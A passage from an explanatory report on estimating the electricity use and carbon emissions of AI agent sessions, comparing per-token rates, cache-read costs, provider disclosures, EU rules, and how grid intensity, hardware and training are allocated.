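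Luo and colleagues attribute the 63-fold gap to a lack of batching, a growing context and pauses for tools. Their mathematics problems help separate these causes, because the problems also ran one at a time but without tools or a long history. They used about 30 joules per output token, 32 times the figure for the busy server, and the agent's tasks used about twice as much as the mathematics problems. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from serving one request at a time, although the mathematics problems and the chats also differed in length.

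For a single user, a smaller machine can use less energy per token than a server. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, divided Apple's published peak power for a Mac Studio, about 300 watts, by its speed with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and got at most 15 joules per token. That is half what Luo and colleagues' server used when it ran a model of the same size on one mathematics problem at a time, but still far more than a busy server uses. Adolf calculates that a 500-token answer on the Mac takes about 2 Wh, although storing the model's parameters at lower precision could cut this by a factor of three or four.

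The owner of a private server can get some of the benefit of batching by running several agents at once, or by letting one agent start several subagents. This lowers the energy per token, but it lowers total electricity use only if the work was going to happen anyway. Adding jobs just to keep the server busy improves the efficiency figure but uses more electricity.

Extended reasoning has a similar effect. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the model generated 75% more tokens with reasoning on for each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. Energy per problem rose from 50 to 87 Wh, while energy per token changed by less than 1%.

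Power limits also affect energy use, and the best setting depends on the load. With one request at a time, capping each GPU at 400 watts instead of 600 reduced power without slowing the model. A cap of 300 watts made it 3.1 times slower and raised the energy per token to 2.5 times its level at 400 watts. At four chat requests a second, however, the 300-watt cap gave the lowest energy per token. A measurement on a private server should therefore state the load and the power limit.

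### Electricity used outside the model

An agent's tools mostly run on ordinary processors. In Luo and colleagues' coding tasks, 47% of tool calls were shell commands, which include running tests, and most of the others read, searched or edited files. While a tool ran, the two GPUs' power draw fell from about 800 to about 150 watts, but the rest of the server stayed on.

The server uses about 770 watts while it waits for a tool, assuming its other parts draw their average power during the wait. A ten-minute test suite would then use almost 130 Wh without producing any tokens, so a token log would not show it. The processors drew 333 watts during the coding tasks and about 340 watts while the server answered chats without tools, so the tools seem to have added little to the power needed to keep the machine running. The waits in the coding tasks must have been short, because the GPUs averaged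 785 watts, close to their level during model calls.

Tools can take up much more of an agent's time. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) timed five kinds of agent on two machines. For an agent that searched a 115 GB collection of documents, the search took more than 80% of the running time. For a coding agent on short programming exercises, running commands and Python code took 25% to 38% of the time on the machine with the slower GPU and up to 65% with the faster GPU. The tools' share was larger with the faster GPU because the model finished its part of the work sooner.

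These are shares of time, and a processor running a test may draw much less power than a GPU running a model. But they show that better GPUs can reduce only part of an agent's electricity use. If a chip halves the energy per token, compiling the code and running the tests still uses the same amount of electricity. That electricity is also the only part a user can still measure at home when the model runs at a commercial provider.

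### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

Very few companies have published measurements from their own services. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed, for Google, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, using power readings from the servers behind the Gemini assistant. For each machine and hour, they multiplied the machine's power by the time it was assigned to Gemini, including idle time, and by the data centre's PUE. They then added up the results and divided by the number of prompts.

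The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors and memory beside them 0.06 Wh, machines kept idle for traffic peaks and failures 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other building overheads 0.02 Wh. The figure excludes training, networks and the user's device.

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure that counts only the active AI chips, as many studies do, and got 0.10 Wh per prompt. In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, a blog post about the study, Vahdat and Dean (2025), two senior Google executives, call this an optimistic scenario at best. The figure is lower partly because it leaves out all energy use except that of the active chips, and partly because it covers only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Across all the data centres, the chips used 0.14 Wh per prompt. Busier and more efficient sites therefore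 explain a factor of 1.4, and the energy use left out explains the other factor of 1.7.

To calculate its median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. Elsworth and colleagues chose this method because a small share of prompts, such as those with very high token counts, use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort a simple average. Long agent sessions fall in that share, so the median is a poor guide to their energy use.

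Elsworth and colleagues also report that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, measured by the full method, which includes idle machines and cooling. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier.

OpenAI has published much less. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he did not say how the figure was measured or what equipment it covered, so it cannot be compared with others. If it covers the whole system, it is about 40% higher than Google's, although Altman's figure is an average and Google's is a median. If it covers only the AI chips, the whole-system figure would be about 0.58 Wh, assuming the chips use the same share of the total as at Google.

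### How far boundaries explain the disagreement

Other estimates for a chatbot answer range much more widely. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, an open database released in October 2026, collected 134 published estimates of the energy of AI tasks from 13 sources. For each one, he recorded whether it counts the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, the building's overheads and the manufacture of the hardware. He then converted the estimates to a common boundary of server plus building:

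- If an estimate covers only the AI chips, he multiplies it by 1.72, the ratio of Google's 0.24 Wh to its 0.14 Wh before rounding.
- If it covers the server but not the building, he multiplies it by 1.13, the median PUE in his sources.
- He leaves all other estimates as they are, including those with no stated boundary.

Bahi's rule has a small inconsistency. His common boundary excludes idle machines, but Google's 0.24 Wh includes them, so estimates that cover only the chips come out about 10% too high. More importantly, the rule cannot correct for how busy a machine was. When Bahi applied it to Google's narrow figure of 0.10 Wh, he got 0.17 Wh, well below the 0.24 Wh Google measured.

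After this conversion, the 33 estimates for a short chat answer still range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of 100. The conversion changed only four of them, including the highest, a 2023 estimate that it raised further. Boundaries therefore explain differences of about a factor of two, and most of the remaining spread comes from model size and method. The lowest estimate is for a model with eight billion parameters, and the highest relies on early assumptions about ChatGPT's hardware.

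The estimates agree much better when they describe similar services. Five of them cover the standard model in ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large commercial service, and range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8. They are Google's measurement, Altman's statement and three calculations by separate groups. None of the five needed converting, so their agreement does not depend on the conversion rule. The agreement may still be partly luck, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what Altman's figure includes.

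Of the 132 estimates with an energy value in Bahi's records, 127 include the AI chips, 112 the rest of the server and 94 the building's overheads. Only one includes idle machines in full, and another 17 include them in part or by approximation. Google's idle machines account for about a tenth of its energy per prompt, so leaving them out makes little difference to an estimate for a service that busy. For the private server with three sessions a day, idle hours make up 70% of the total.

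## Estimating electricity when the provider publishes no figures

Most agents run on closed models such as Claude and GPT, and nobody outside the companies that run them can measure the servers' electricity use. Users do have a token record for each call, and they can multiply the tokens of each type by a rate in watt-hours per million tokens. The hard part is finding the rate. To estimate it, researchers have scaled up estimates for a single chatbot answer, divided a server's power by the tokens it handles, measured open models that perform like the closed ones, and used prices as a stand-in for energy.

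### From one chatbot answer to a rate per token

Epoch AI estimated its 0.3 Wh for a typical chatbot answer by counting the operations the model performs. It assumed that GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, uses 100 billion parameters (the stored numbers that make up a model) to generate each token, with two operations per parameter. An answer of 500 tokens then takes 100 trillion operations. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, could do them in a tenth of a second at top speed, but Epoch AI assumed that chips serving a chatbot reach only a tenth of that speed, so the answer takes one second. The chip and its share of the server and building can draw 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed they draw 70% of that on average. One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh.

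OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, so the parameter count is a guess. The assumed chip speed is based partly on prices. Epoch AI calculated that a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, would cost 22 cents if the chips ran at top speed. Hosting companies charged $3.50 on average, so Epoch AI concluded that the chips must run far below top speed. This assumes that the companies make no profit. If they do, the chips do more work per hour than Epoch AI concluded, and each answer takes less energy.

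Long prompts use much more electricity. During prefill, the model relates each token to all the tokens before it, so part of the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI estimated 2.5 Wh for a query with 10,000 input tokens and 40 Wh for one with 100,000, but added that better algorithms could almost certainly reduce the energy needed for very long inputs.

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, turned these estimates into rates for each type of token. He started from the query with 100,000 input tokens and about 530 output tokens. Anthropic charged five times as much for output as for input, so he assumed that an output token also uses five times the energy:

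40 Wh = 0.1 × input rate + 0.00053 × 5 × input rate

The equation takes token counts in millions and gives about 390 Wh per million fresh input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. He set the rate for cache reads at 39 Wh per million because Anthropic charged a tenth as much for them as for input. He called all of this "napkin math" and wrote that he had no idea whether the cache rates were reasonable.

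Couch chose the longest query to err on the high side. The same calculation with 10,000 input tokens gives rates about half as large. He also had to assume that Claude Opus 4.5, the model he mostly used, takes about as much energy per token as GPT-4o.

The 40 Wh behind his rates looks high. Ruf and Detyniecki's chip used 0.28 Wh to read 112,000 tokens with a model of eight billion parameters. Multiplying that by 12.5 for a model of 100 billion parameters, and by Bahi's 1.72 for the rest of the server and the building, gives about 6 Wh. Energy does not scale exactly with model size, but a gap this large suggests that 390 Wh is too much for fresh input.

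### Couch's rates applied to the 100-call session

| Token type | Tokens | Wh per million | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 218,000 | 390 | 85 Wh |
| Cache reads | 11,682,000 | 39 | 456 Wh |
| Output | 30,000 | 1,950 | 59 Wh |
| Total | 11,930,000 | | 599 Wh |

The session uses about 600 Wh, as much as 2,000 ordinary chatbot answers at 0.3 Wh each. Three-quarters of that comes from cache reads, the token type whose energy rate is least certain. The session uses about 190 Wh if a cache read takes 1% of the energy of a fresh input token, and about 1,280 Wh if it takes 25%. Doubling the energy assumed per output token would add only 59 Wh.

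Couch's 10% was a price ratio, and prices have since changed. On Claude Fable 5.2, a cache read costs 2.5% as much as fresh input. Repeating Couch's method with that ratio lowers the estimate for the session from 600 to about 260 Wh, even if the servers do the same work.

### What a cache read costs

Two recent models of the underlying computation give a higher ratio than any of Anthropic's prices. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula from the arithmetic and memory traffic that a model needs, and fits it to measurements of 13 open models on H100 chips with a typical error of 12%. The paper then applies the formula to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, handling the median request from GitHub Copilot's coding agent. That request has 68,000 tokens of context, 63,000 of them cached, and a reply of 247 tokens.

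| Part of the work | Only the 5,000 new tokens | Full context, no cache | Full context, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing the prompt | 89 J | 1,208 J | 89 J |
| Reading stored context while writing | 43 J | 574 J | 574 J |
| Other work per output token | 6 J | 6 J | 6 J |
| Total | 138 J | 1,788 J | 669 J |

Caching removes 93% of the energy for processing the prompt but none of the energy for reading the stored context, so the cached request still uses 4.8 times as much energy as a request with only the new tokens. Dividing these figures by the token counts gives about 0.008 joules for a cached token and 0.026 joules for a fresh one, which the chip has to process as well as read. A cached token therefore uses about 32% as much energy as a fresh one.

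Vartziotis and colleagues reach a similar ratio for a large closed model. They estimate that the typical call on Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses 11.5 Wh. It would use 0.66 Wh if cached context took no energy and 30.1 Wh if the chip processed all of it afresh. The cached tokens therefore use 10.8 Wh, 37% of the 29.4 Wh they would use if processed afresh. Per million tokens, that is about 71 Wh for cache reads and 192 Wh for fresh input. Couch's rate is little more than half as high for cache reads and twice as high for fresh input, so his two errors would partly cancel out in a long session.

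Vartziotis and colleagues calibrated their estimate on requests with 500 input tokens, but the contexts in their records are hundreds of times longer. They support the form of the calculation with an experiment on three open models, in which the time per output token grew almost linearly with context length. In the two models that used a cache, cached context slowed output as much as uncached context did. But the experiment measured time, not energy, and the energy each memory access takes is still uncertain. Using the energy that an H100 needs to stream data from memory would cut their total by a factor of 3.2 under one reading of their formula and by 7% under another. They place their figures at or towards the high end of the plausible range.

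Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, uses a lower ratio, in which a cache read uses a sixth as much energy per token as fresh input. He counts a fresh input token as 0.30 of an output token and a cached one as 0.05. With that ratio and Couch's other rates, the invented session would use about 900 Wh.

A single rate for cache reads is an approximation, because the chip's work depends on the context length multiplied by the reply length. Scaling Vartziotis and colleagues' typical call to the invented session, where replies are 300 tokens long, gives roughly 700 Wh. Doubling the replies to 600 tokens would raise that estimate to about 1,400 Wh, while Couch's rates would add only 59 Wh for the extra output.

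These differences become large over weeks of work. The engineer in Vartziotis and colleagues' study used 0.99 billion tokens in ten weeks, 94.8% of them cache reads. Their model gives 37 kWh if cache reads are assumed to use no energy. Including the energy used to read stored context gives 248 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585 kWh depending on the assumed size of the models. Treating cache reads as fresh input gives 456 kWh. EcoLogits, a free estimating tool that counts energy only for output tokens, gives 10 kWh for the same work.

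### Starting from the server

Another way to find a rate is to divide a server's power by the number of tokens it handles. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study published in 2026 by researchers at Microsoft, calculate the energy of a query in this way:

energy in Wh = PUE × server power in kW × output tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3.6)

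Suppose a server draws 10 kW and generates 10,000 tokens a second across all its users. A 500-token answer takes a twentieth of a second of the server's time, which uses 0.5 kJ, or 0.14 Wh. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 gives 0.17 Wh.

For models with more than 200 billion parameters on H100 servers, Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They argue that widely quoted higher figures are 4 to 20 times too high because they come from tests without the batching used in commercial services. They estimate that long reasoning and agentic queries use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones, because they produce more tokens and the server can handle fewer of them at once. If a tenth of all queries involved long reasoning, total consumption could more than double.

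The formula is simple because most of the detail is in the server speed, which depends on the lengths of the input and the reply. Oviedo and colleagues fit that relationship to benchmarks for each model, without a separate term for cached context. When Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to their own measurements, its typical error was more than 60%. They measured smaller models than Oviedo and colleagues describe, so the error for a commercial service may differ.

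Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, applied the server method to an agent's mix of tokens in November. The estimate uses Kimi K3, an open model, on a server with eight recent NVIDIA chips. The chips draw up to 11.2 kW and the rest of the server about 1.5 kW, and a PUE of 1.25 brings the total to 15.9 kW. Based on a public benchmark, the server processes about 48,000 tokens a second, or 124 billion a month. Assuming the server is 75% busy, Wickham estimated 0.14 kWh per million tokens, counting input and output together.

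That figure is about a third too high on his own assumptions. Idle chips still draw about 30% of full power, so at 75% load each token takes about 10% more energy than at full load. Wickham added the 10% to the server's power, which falls at lower load, and also cut the number of tokens to 75%, so he counted the lower load twice. Adjusting for load once gives about 0.10 kWh per million tokens.

The server load is a guess, and by Wickham's own figures a server at 25% load uses 90% more energy per token than a full one. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026), published benchmarks often reflect highly optimised, busy servers, while real ones can have uneven demand and long idle periods. The large commercial providers may keep their servers busier than most, but they don't publish their load figures.

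### Matching closed models to open ones

Anyone can measure a closed model's speed by timing its replies, even though its electricity use is not public. Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, used this to build CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which it released on 29 September 2026. The group first measured more than 20 open models, ranging from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on different chips and with different numbers of simultaneous requests. It made over 2,400 test runs and measured 425 million tokens.

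For a closed model, Llopis-Garcia writes, the group then finds the five measured open models closest to it. It uses the closed model's published speed and response time to infer how many requests its servers handle at once, and estimates energy from the open models' measurements at that number of requests. This works if closed models run on similar hardware, and in a similar way, to open models with similar performance. The method would overestimate the energy use of a provider with unusually efficient servers. Llopis-Garcia reports that the group puts the combined uncertainty at +62%.

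Google's models run on its own chips, and no public tool measures how much energy those chips use. For Gemini, the group instead starts from the figure Google published for its AI chips and adjusts it for each model's observed performance.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* compares models on the same sets of tokens, taken from records of real chat and coding sessions. Energy use for the same task can differ by more than a factor of 30 between models. Larger models such as Opus and Sol use nearly four times as much energy as lighter ones such as Haiku and Terra. On the same model, a typical agentic session uses 27 times as much as a typical chat session, and a heavy one more than 100 times as much. These multiples compare whole sessions, so they are smaller than multiples that start from a single chatbot answer. Because every model gets the same number of tokens, the comparison also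 leaves out differences in how many calls each would need to finish the job.

The CLEER dashboard gives energy per session, and the group asks anyone who needs its per-token rates to contact it. The dashboard is therefore more useful for choosing between models than for calculating how much electricity the invented session used.

*The Real Cost of Context* (2026) describes a way to estimate electricity from response time alone, without matching models. The method involves timing a model on local hardware, finding the local workload that takes as long as a call to the commercial service, and using the local machine's energy as the estimate. It needs nothing from the provider except the reply. But the provider's chips may draw very different power from the local ones, and a call also takes longer when it waits in a queue.

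### Energy from price

Price is the one figure that every provider publishes for every model, and several of these estimates depend on it. Couch used price ratios between types of token, while Wickham used price to compare models. Wickham paid an average of $0.69 per million tokens for Kimi K3, so 0.14 kWh per million tokens became 0.20 kWh per dollar. He then applied that rate to the $5,871 he had spent on coding agents in just over six months, across more than eight models, and got about 1,200 kWh. Counting the load once would give about 860 kWh.

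Wickham assumes that electricity is the main cost of serving one more token and that companies set prices rationally, though he considers the second assumption probably not very reasonable. In CLEER, which offers a partial test, the cheaper of two models had the higher estimated energy in about one in five comparisons. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so price does help predict which of two models uses more energy, but it is much less useful for estimating how much more.

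Price cuts also distort the estimates. At 0.20 kWh per dollar, the estimate for the cache reads in the invented session would be 2.3 kWh at Claude Fable 5's price and 0.6 kWh at Fable 5.1's.

Couch checked his estimate against Anthropic's total electricity use. His typical day of use cost about $17.50 and took 1,300 Wh, or about 75 Wh per dollar. If all of Anthropic's revenue, then about $10 billion a year, bought tokens at that rate, its models would draw 85 megawatts on average. Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's estimate, put the actual figure at more than 80 megawatts. Because You's figure is a minimum, this check can rule out rates that are far too low but not higher ones, such as Wickham's, which would imply about 230 megawatts.

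The methods give these results for the invented session:

| Method | Electricity |
|---|---|
| 100 chatbot answers at 0.3 Wh each | 30 Wh |
| Couch's rates | 600 Wh |
| Couch's rates, with cache reads at 1% to 25% of fresh input | 190 to 1,280 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues' typical call, scaled to the session | about 700 Wh |
| Wickham's rate per dollar, at Claude Fable 5.2 prices | 1,140 Wh (840 Wh with the load counted once) |
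| Wickham's rate per million tokens, for Kimi K3 | 1,670 Wh (1,200 Wh with the load counted once) |

Wickham's rate per token is probably too high for this session, because about 8% of his Kimi K3 tokens were fresh input, compared with 2% here. Apart from the chatbot figure, the central estimates differ by a factor of about two to three. Anyone quoting a single number for a session like this should also give the range.

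### Eight weeks of one person's use

In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), Zeke Hausfather, a climate researcher at the payments company Stripe, applied several of these methods to his own records. Between 31 May and 25 July, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code. They led to more than 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were cache reads and only 0.4% were output.

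Claude Code's log repeats a reply's usage record on several lines, so Hausfather counted each reply once. Adding up every line would have multiplied the token count by 2.2. He used Claude Code to write the analysis, which at first doubled his total because the log files existed in two copies. He noticed only because the numbers seemed too high.

His best estimate for the eight weeks is 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, or roughly 600 times the energy of a median chatbot prompt. Multiplying his 1,138 prompts by a chatbot figure would have given about 0.3 kWh. He estimates that he used 3 kWh on an average day and 11 kWh on his heaviest, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis.

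For the central estimate, Hausfather used rates per token from the carbon accounting company Watershed and counted cache reads at 10% of the rate for fresh input. The low and high ends of his range come mainly from changing that share to 1% and 25%. He also tried Couch's rates and those of claude-carbon, a tool that infers energy from prices, and both gave totals within the range. Their agreement is only limited support for the estimate, because all three calculations set cache reads at about 10%.

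The range may well be too narrow at the top. The ratios of 32% and 37% from the two models of the computation both lie above his upper limit of 25%. Dividing each person's electricity by their tokens shows the same problem:

| Estimate | Share of cache reads | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 96% | 53 (22 to 103) |
| Wickham, six months | 98% | 200 (143 with the load counted once) |
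| Vartziotis and colleagues, ten weeks | 95% | 248 (105 to 586) |

All three used mostly Claude models, and almost all their tokens were cache reads, yet their central estimates differ by nearly a factor of five. Some of the difference may be real, since longer replies and larger models use more energy per token. Most of it probably comes from the rates they assumed, since none of the three could measure anything on Anthropic's servers.

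Hausfather also explains why his median session used about 600 Wh and Couch's used 41 Wh. Couch's median session had 24 calls and 592,000 tokens, while Hausfather's had more than 100 calls and around ten million tokens, including the work of numerous subagents on large data projects. Hausfather's session had 17 times as many tokens and used 15 times as much electricity, so the two estimates of energy per token are close, and the difference is in how much work a session contains. Hausfather's median session is also close to the invented one in calls, tokens and electricity.

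Energy estimates can also be too low because logs miss subagent calls. In Vartziotis and colleagues' records, the main session's log included only the last call of each subagent. For 106 delegated tasks, it recorded 6 million of the almost 60 million tokens that the subagents used. The energy estimate for these tasks was too low by a factor of only 1.6, because the last call had the largest context and most of the missing work ran on Haiku, a small model. The correction raised their estimate for the ten weeks by about 5%, but it would matter much more for someone who delegates often or uses large models for subagents.

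### What providers have disclosed

According to Llopis-Garcia, no major provider had published the energy its models use per token as of October 2026. Google and the French company Mistral have published figures for a chatbot answer, and OpenAI's chief executive has given one without explaining how it was calculated. Anthropic, whose models all three people above mostly used, has published neither kind of figure. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has disclosed how its models compare in energy use.

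Mistral estimates that a 400-token reply from its assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 gCO2e, as msandbu notes in *How big is a fish*. Mistral worked with a consultancy and the French environment agency and counted the manufacture of hardware, which most estimates leave out. But it did not state how many input tokens the reply involved, so nobody can use the figure to derive a rate for cache reads. In February 2026, Willison called Mistral's figure the best data available but criticised it for not separating the energy used to train a model from the energy used to run it.

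The large cloud companies report emissions to business customers. Google lists its Gemini service separately, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft do not break the figures down by model. Berget AI, a small Swedish provider, began showing customers the emissions of each request in October 2026. Its *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) explains that the calculation takes caching into account. Berget AI runs open models on hardware whose power use it can know, and it has little to lose by revealing how efficient they are.

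The larger companies have more reason to withhold energy figures. Epoch AI points out that the figures could reveal trade secrets, although it argues that public confusion does not help AI developers either. Boris Gamazaychikov, who leads Sustainable AI Group, told Heatmap News he hopes providers who think CLEER is wrong will "prove it with some actual data".

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires energy data from providers. Annex XI, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires providers of general-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, to keep technical documentation that includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026,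 according to Euronews's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), also commit to keeping the documentation up to date.

The requirement is of little use to someone running an agent. Providers must show the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, but they don't have to give customers energy figures. It is also unclear which energy the law means. Llopis-Garcia thinks it is mainly the energy used for training, because the requirement is in a part of the annex about model development, right after training time and computing power. But the wording does not limit the figure to training, and another annex of the same law specifies training where legislators meant only training. The EU amended the Act in July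 2026 without settling the question. Even a complete figure for running a model would be a single total that didn't show how much of the electricity went to cache reads.

The Commission could still specify how providers must measure energy use. It has commissioned a study of how to measure the energy used in training and running models, which may also lead to an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. On 8 October 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into the matter and urged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). A separate EU scheme rates whole data centres, so it will not show how much electricity any one model uses (European Commission, *Commission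 Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, 2026).

The EU already requires companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million to publish the emissions of the goods and services they buy, wherever these are significant, even if their suppliers need not disclose them. From 2027, revised standards also ask these companies to list purchased cloud and data-centre services separately where applicable. Llopis-Garcia treats AI models as one of these services. A company that runs thousands of agent sessions may therefore have to report their emissions, and for now it has to estimate the electricity itself.

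## Converting electricity into carbon emissions

Turning an electricity estimate into emissions takes one multiplication and two additions:

emissions = electricity × carbon intensity + share of hardware manufacture + share of model training

The arithmetic is easy, but every term involves a choice, and these choices can change the result for the same agent session more than tenfold.

### One session on five electricity supplies

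At Couch's rates, the invented session of 100 calls uses about 0.6 kWh. The US average carbon intensity in the table comes from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues, 2026), a Watershed-led accounting method for companies. The other intensities come from Llopis-Garcia.

| Electricity supply | Carbon intensity (gCO2e per kWh) | Emissions of the session |
|---|---|---|
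| Sweden | 38 | 23 g |
| France | 53 | 32 g |
| US average | 341 | 205 g |
| World average | 483 | 290 g |
| Gas burned at the data centre | 640 | 384 g |

Every row has the same tokens, chips and energy per token, but the session emits 17 times as much carbon on gas power as on Sweden's grid. An agent running on gas would have to use 94% less electricity to match the Swedish figure. Regional carbon intensities vary more than fivefold within the United States alone.

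The US average of 341 g counts only emissions from power stations' chimneys, while the Swedish, French and world figures also count emissions from extracting and transporting the fuel. With those included, the US average for 2023 was 393 g, and the session emits 236 g. None of these figures includes the electricity lost in transit from the power station, which is about 4% in the United States.

### Yearly, hourly and marginal intensity

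Carbon intensity can vary widely within a day, which a yearly average does not show. *AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026), a study of when and where to run agents, lists 2025 averages of 68 g for Finland, 164 g for Austria, 174 g for Great Britain and 208 g for California. California has the highest average of the four, but it has the widest daily swings and some of the cleanest hours, because solar power lowers its intensity during the day.

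An hourly figure is more accurate if the user knows when and where each call ran, but customers of a commercial provider rarely do. Llopis-Garcia therefore uses yearly averages and argues that they suit a company's accounts, which cover a year. With yearly averages, however, customers' reported emissions don't fall when a provider moves its work to cleaner hours.

Another choice is between average and marginal intensity. Average intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by its total output, while marginal intensity covers only the generation that responds to extra demand. Suppose a grid runs mostly on nuclear power and averages 40 g per kWh, but its utilities build gas plants that emit 640 g per kWh to supply new data centres. The invented session emits 24 g by the average figure and 384 g by the marginal one.

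Bistline and colleagues consider the long-run marginal rate, which accounts for power plants that companies build or cancel because of a lasting change in demand. In theory, it may be the better measure for a load as large and fast-growing as AI. But it depends on a forecast of what utilities will build, so researchers dispute how to calculate it and few companies use it. Bistline and colleagues suggest it as an optional addition to the average rate.

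### Purchased clean power and on-site gas

Many AI companies sign contracts with wind and solar farms or buy certificates that each represent a quantity of renewable electricity. The GHG Protocol, whose accounting rules most large companies follow, asks them to report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based figure uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based figure uses the carbon intensity of the electricity the company has contracted for, wherever that electricity physically goes.

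Location-based and market-based figures can differ widely. Meta reported that training Llama 3.3 emitted 11,390 tonnes on a location basis and zero on a market basis. Google's figure of 0.03 g for a median Gemini prompt is also market-based. About 0.01 g of that comes mainly from making the hardware, which leaves 0.02 g for 0.24 Wh of electricity, or roughly 80 g per kWh. At the US average, the same electricity would emit about 0.08 g.

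The market-based figure gives providers a reason to pay for clean power, but the certificates may come from a different place or time of day than the data centre's demand. A provider could also assign all its clean power to one product, which would push that product's reported emissions towards zero without the company buying any more clean power. Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting both figures and ask providers to explain how they divide clean power among their products. There is no agreed method yet for passing either figure on to the customer who ran the agent.

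On-site gas causes the opposite problem, because it can make a data centre's electricity dirtier than the local grid's. About 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is due to have its own generation, and nearly three-quarters of that would use natural gas. A customer who applies the grid average for northern Virginia, 304 g, to a data centre running on its own gas would report less than half of the actual emissions from its electricity. Few customers could notice the mistake, since providers seldom disclose which site handled a call.

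### Sharing out the hardware

Llopis-Garcia assigns each task a share of the emissions from making and transporting the server it runs on. He starts with about 3,970 kg for a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips and assumes that it lasts five years and is busy 75% of the time, which gives 118 million seconds of work. Dividing the emissions by those seconds, and then by the number of tokens the server generates per second, gives the share for each token.

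An agent's cache reads take much less of the server's time than its output, so he first converts all tokens into "effective tokens":

effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × fresh input + 0.05 × cache reads) ÷ 1.339

The divisor is needed because his energy figures per output token already include the energy for reading a typical prompt. The invented session's 11.93 million tokens become 0.51 million effective tokens. For a large "frontier" model, the session's share of emissions is then 6.5 g from the hardware and about 3 g from constructing the data centre.

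Bistline and colleagues get a much higher figure. They spread the 164 kg emitted in making one chip over four years and assume that the chip processes 2.4 billion tokens a year. That gives 17 g per million tokens of any kind, or 203 g for the session, as much as the session's electricity emits at the US average. The assumed number of tokens looks far too low for agents. The engineer in Vartziotis and colleagues' study used almost a billion tokens in ten weeks. At the assumed 2.4 billion tokens per chip, one person working at that pace would occupy two chips all year.

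### Sharing out the training

Training emissions are harder to allocate, because training happens once and the model then processes an unknown number of tokens. Both methods divide these emissions by the number of tokens the model is assumed to process in its lifetime. Bistline and colleagues assume 10,000 tonnes and 100 trillion tokens, which gives 100 g per million tokens. Llopis-Garcia uses the 8,930 tonnes that Meta reported for the largest Llama 3.1 model and a lifetime of 695 trillion tokens, which gives 13 g.

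Llopis-Garcia's lifetime figure comes from the only token volume a provider has disclosed for a single model. OpenAI announced that GPT-5-Codex, a coding model, had served more than 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks, and he extended that rate to a year. At that rate, the model would pass Bistline and colleagues' lifetime total in under eight weeks, so their default is probably too high for a popular coding model. His own figure combines the training of a Meta model with the traffic of OpenAI's, and Meta's model almost certainly served far fewer tokens.

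| Part of the session's footprint | Llopis-Garcia, frontier model | Bistline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 0.6 kWh at 341 g | 205 g | 205 g |
| Hardware, plus buildings for Llopis-Garcia | 9 g | 203 g |
| Training | 153 g | 1,193 g |
| Total | 367 g | 1,601 g |

Leaving out hardware and training therefore removes 44% of the footprint by one method and 87% by the other. The omitted share grows as the electricity gets cleaner. In Sweden, electricity accounts for only 23 g, so by Llopis-Garcia's figures most of the session's footprint would come from training.

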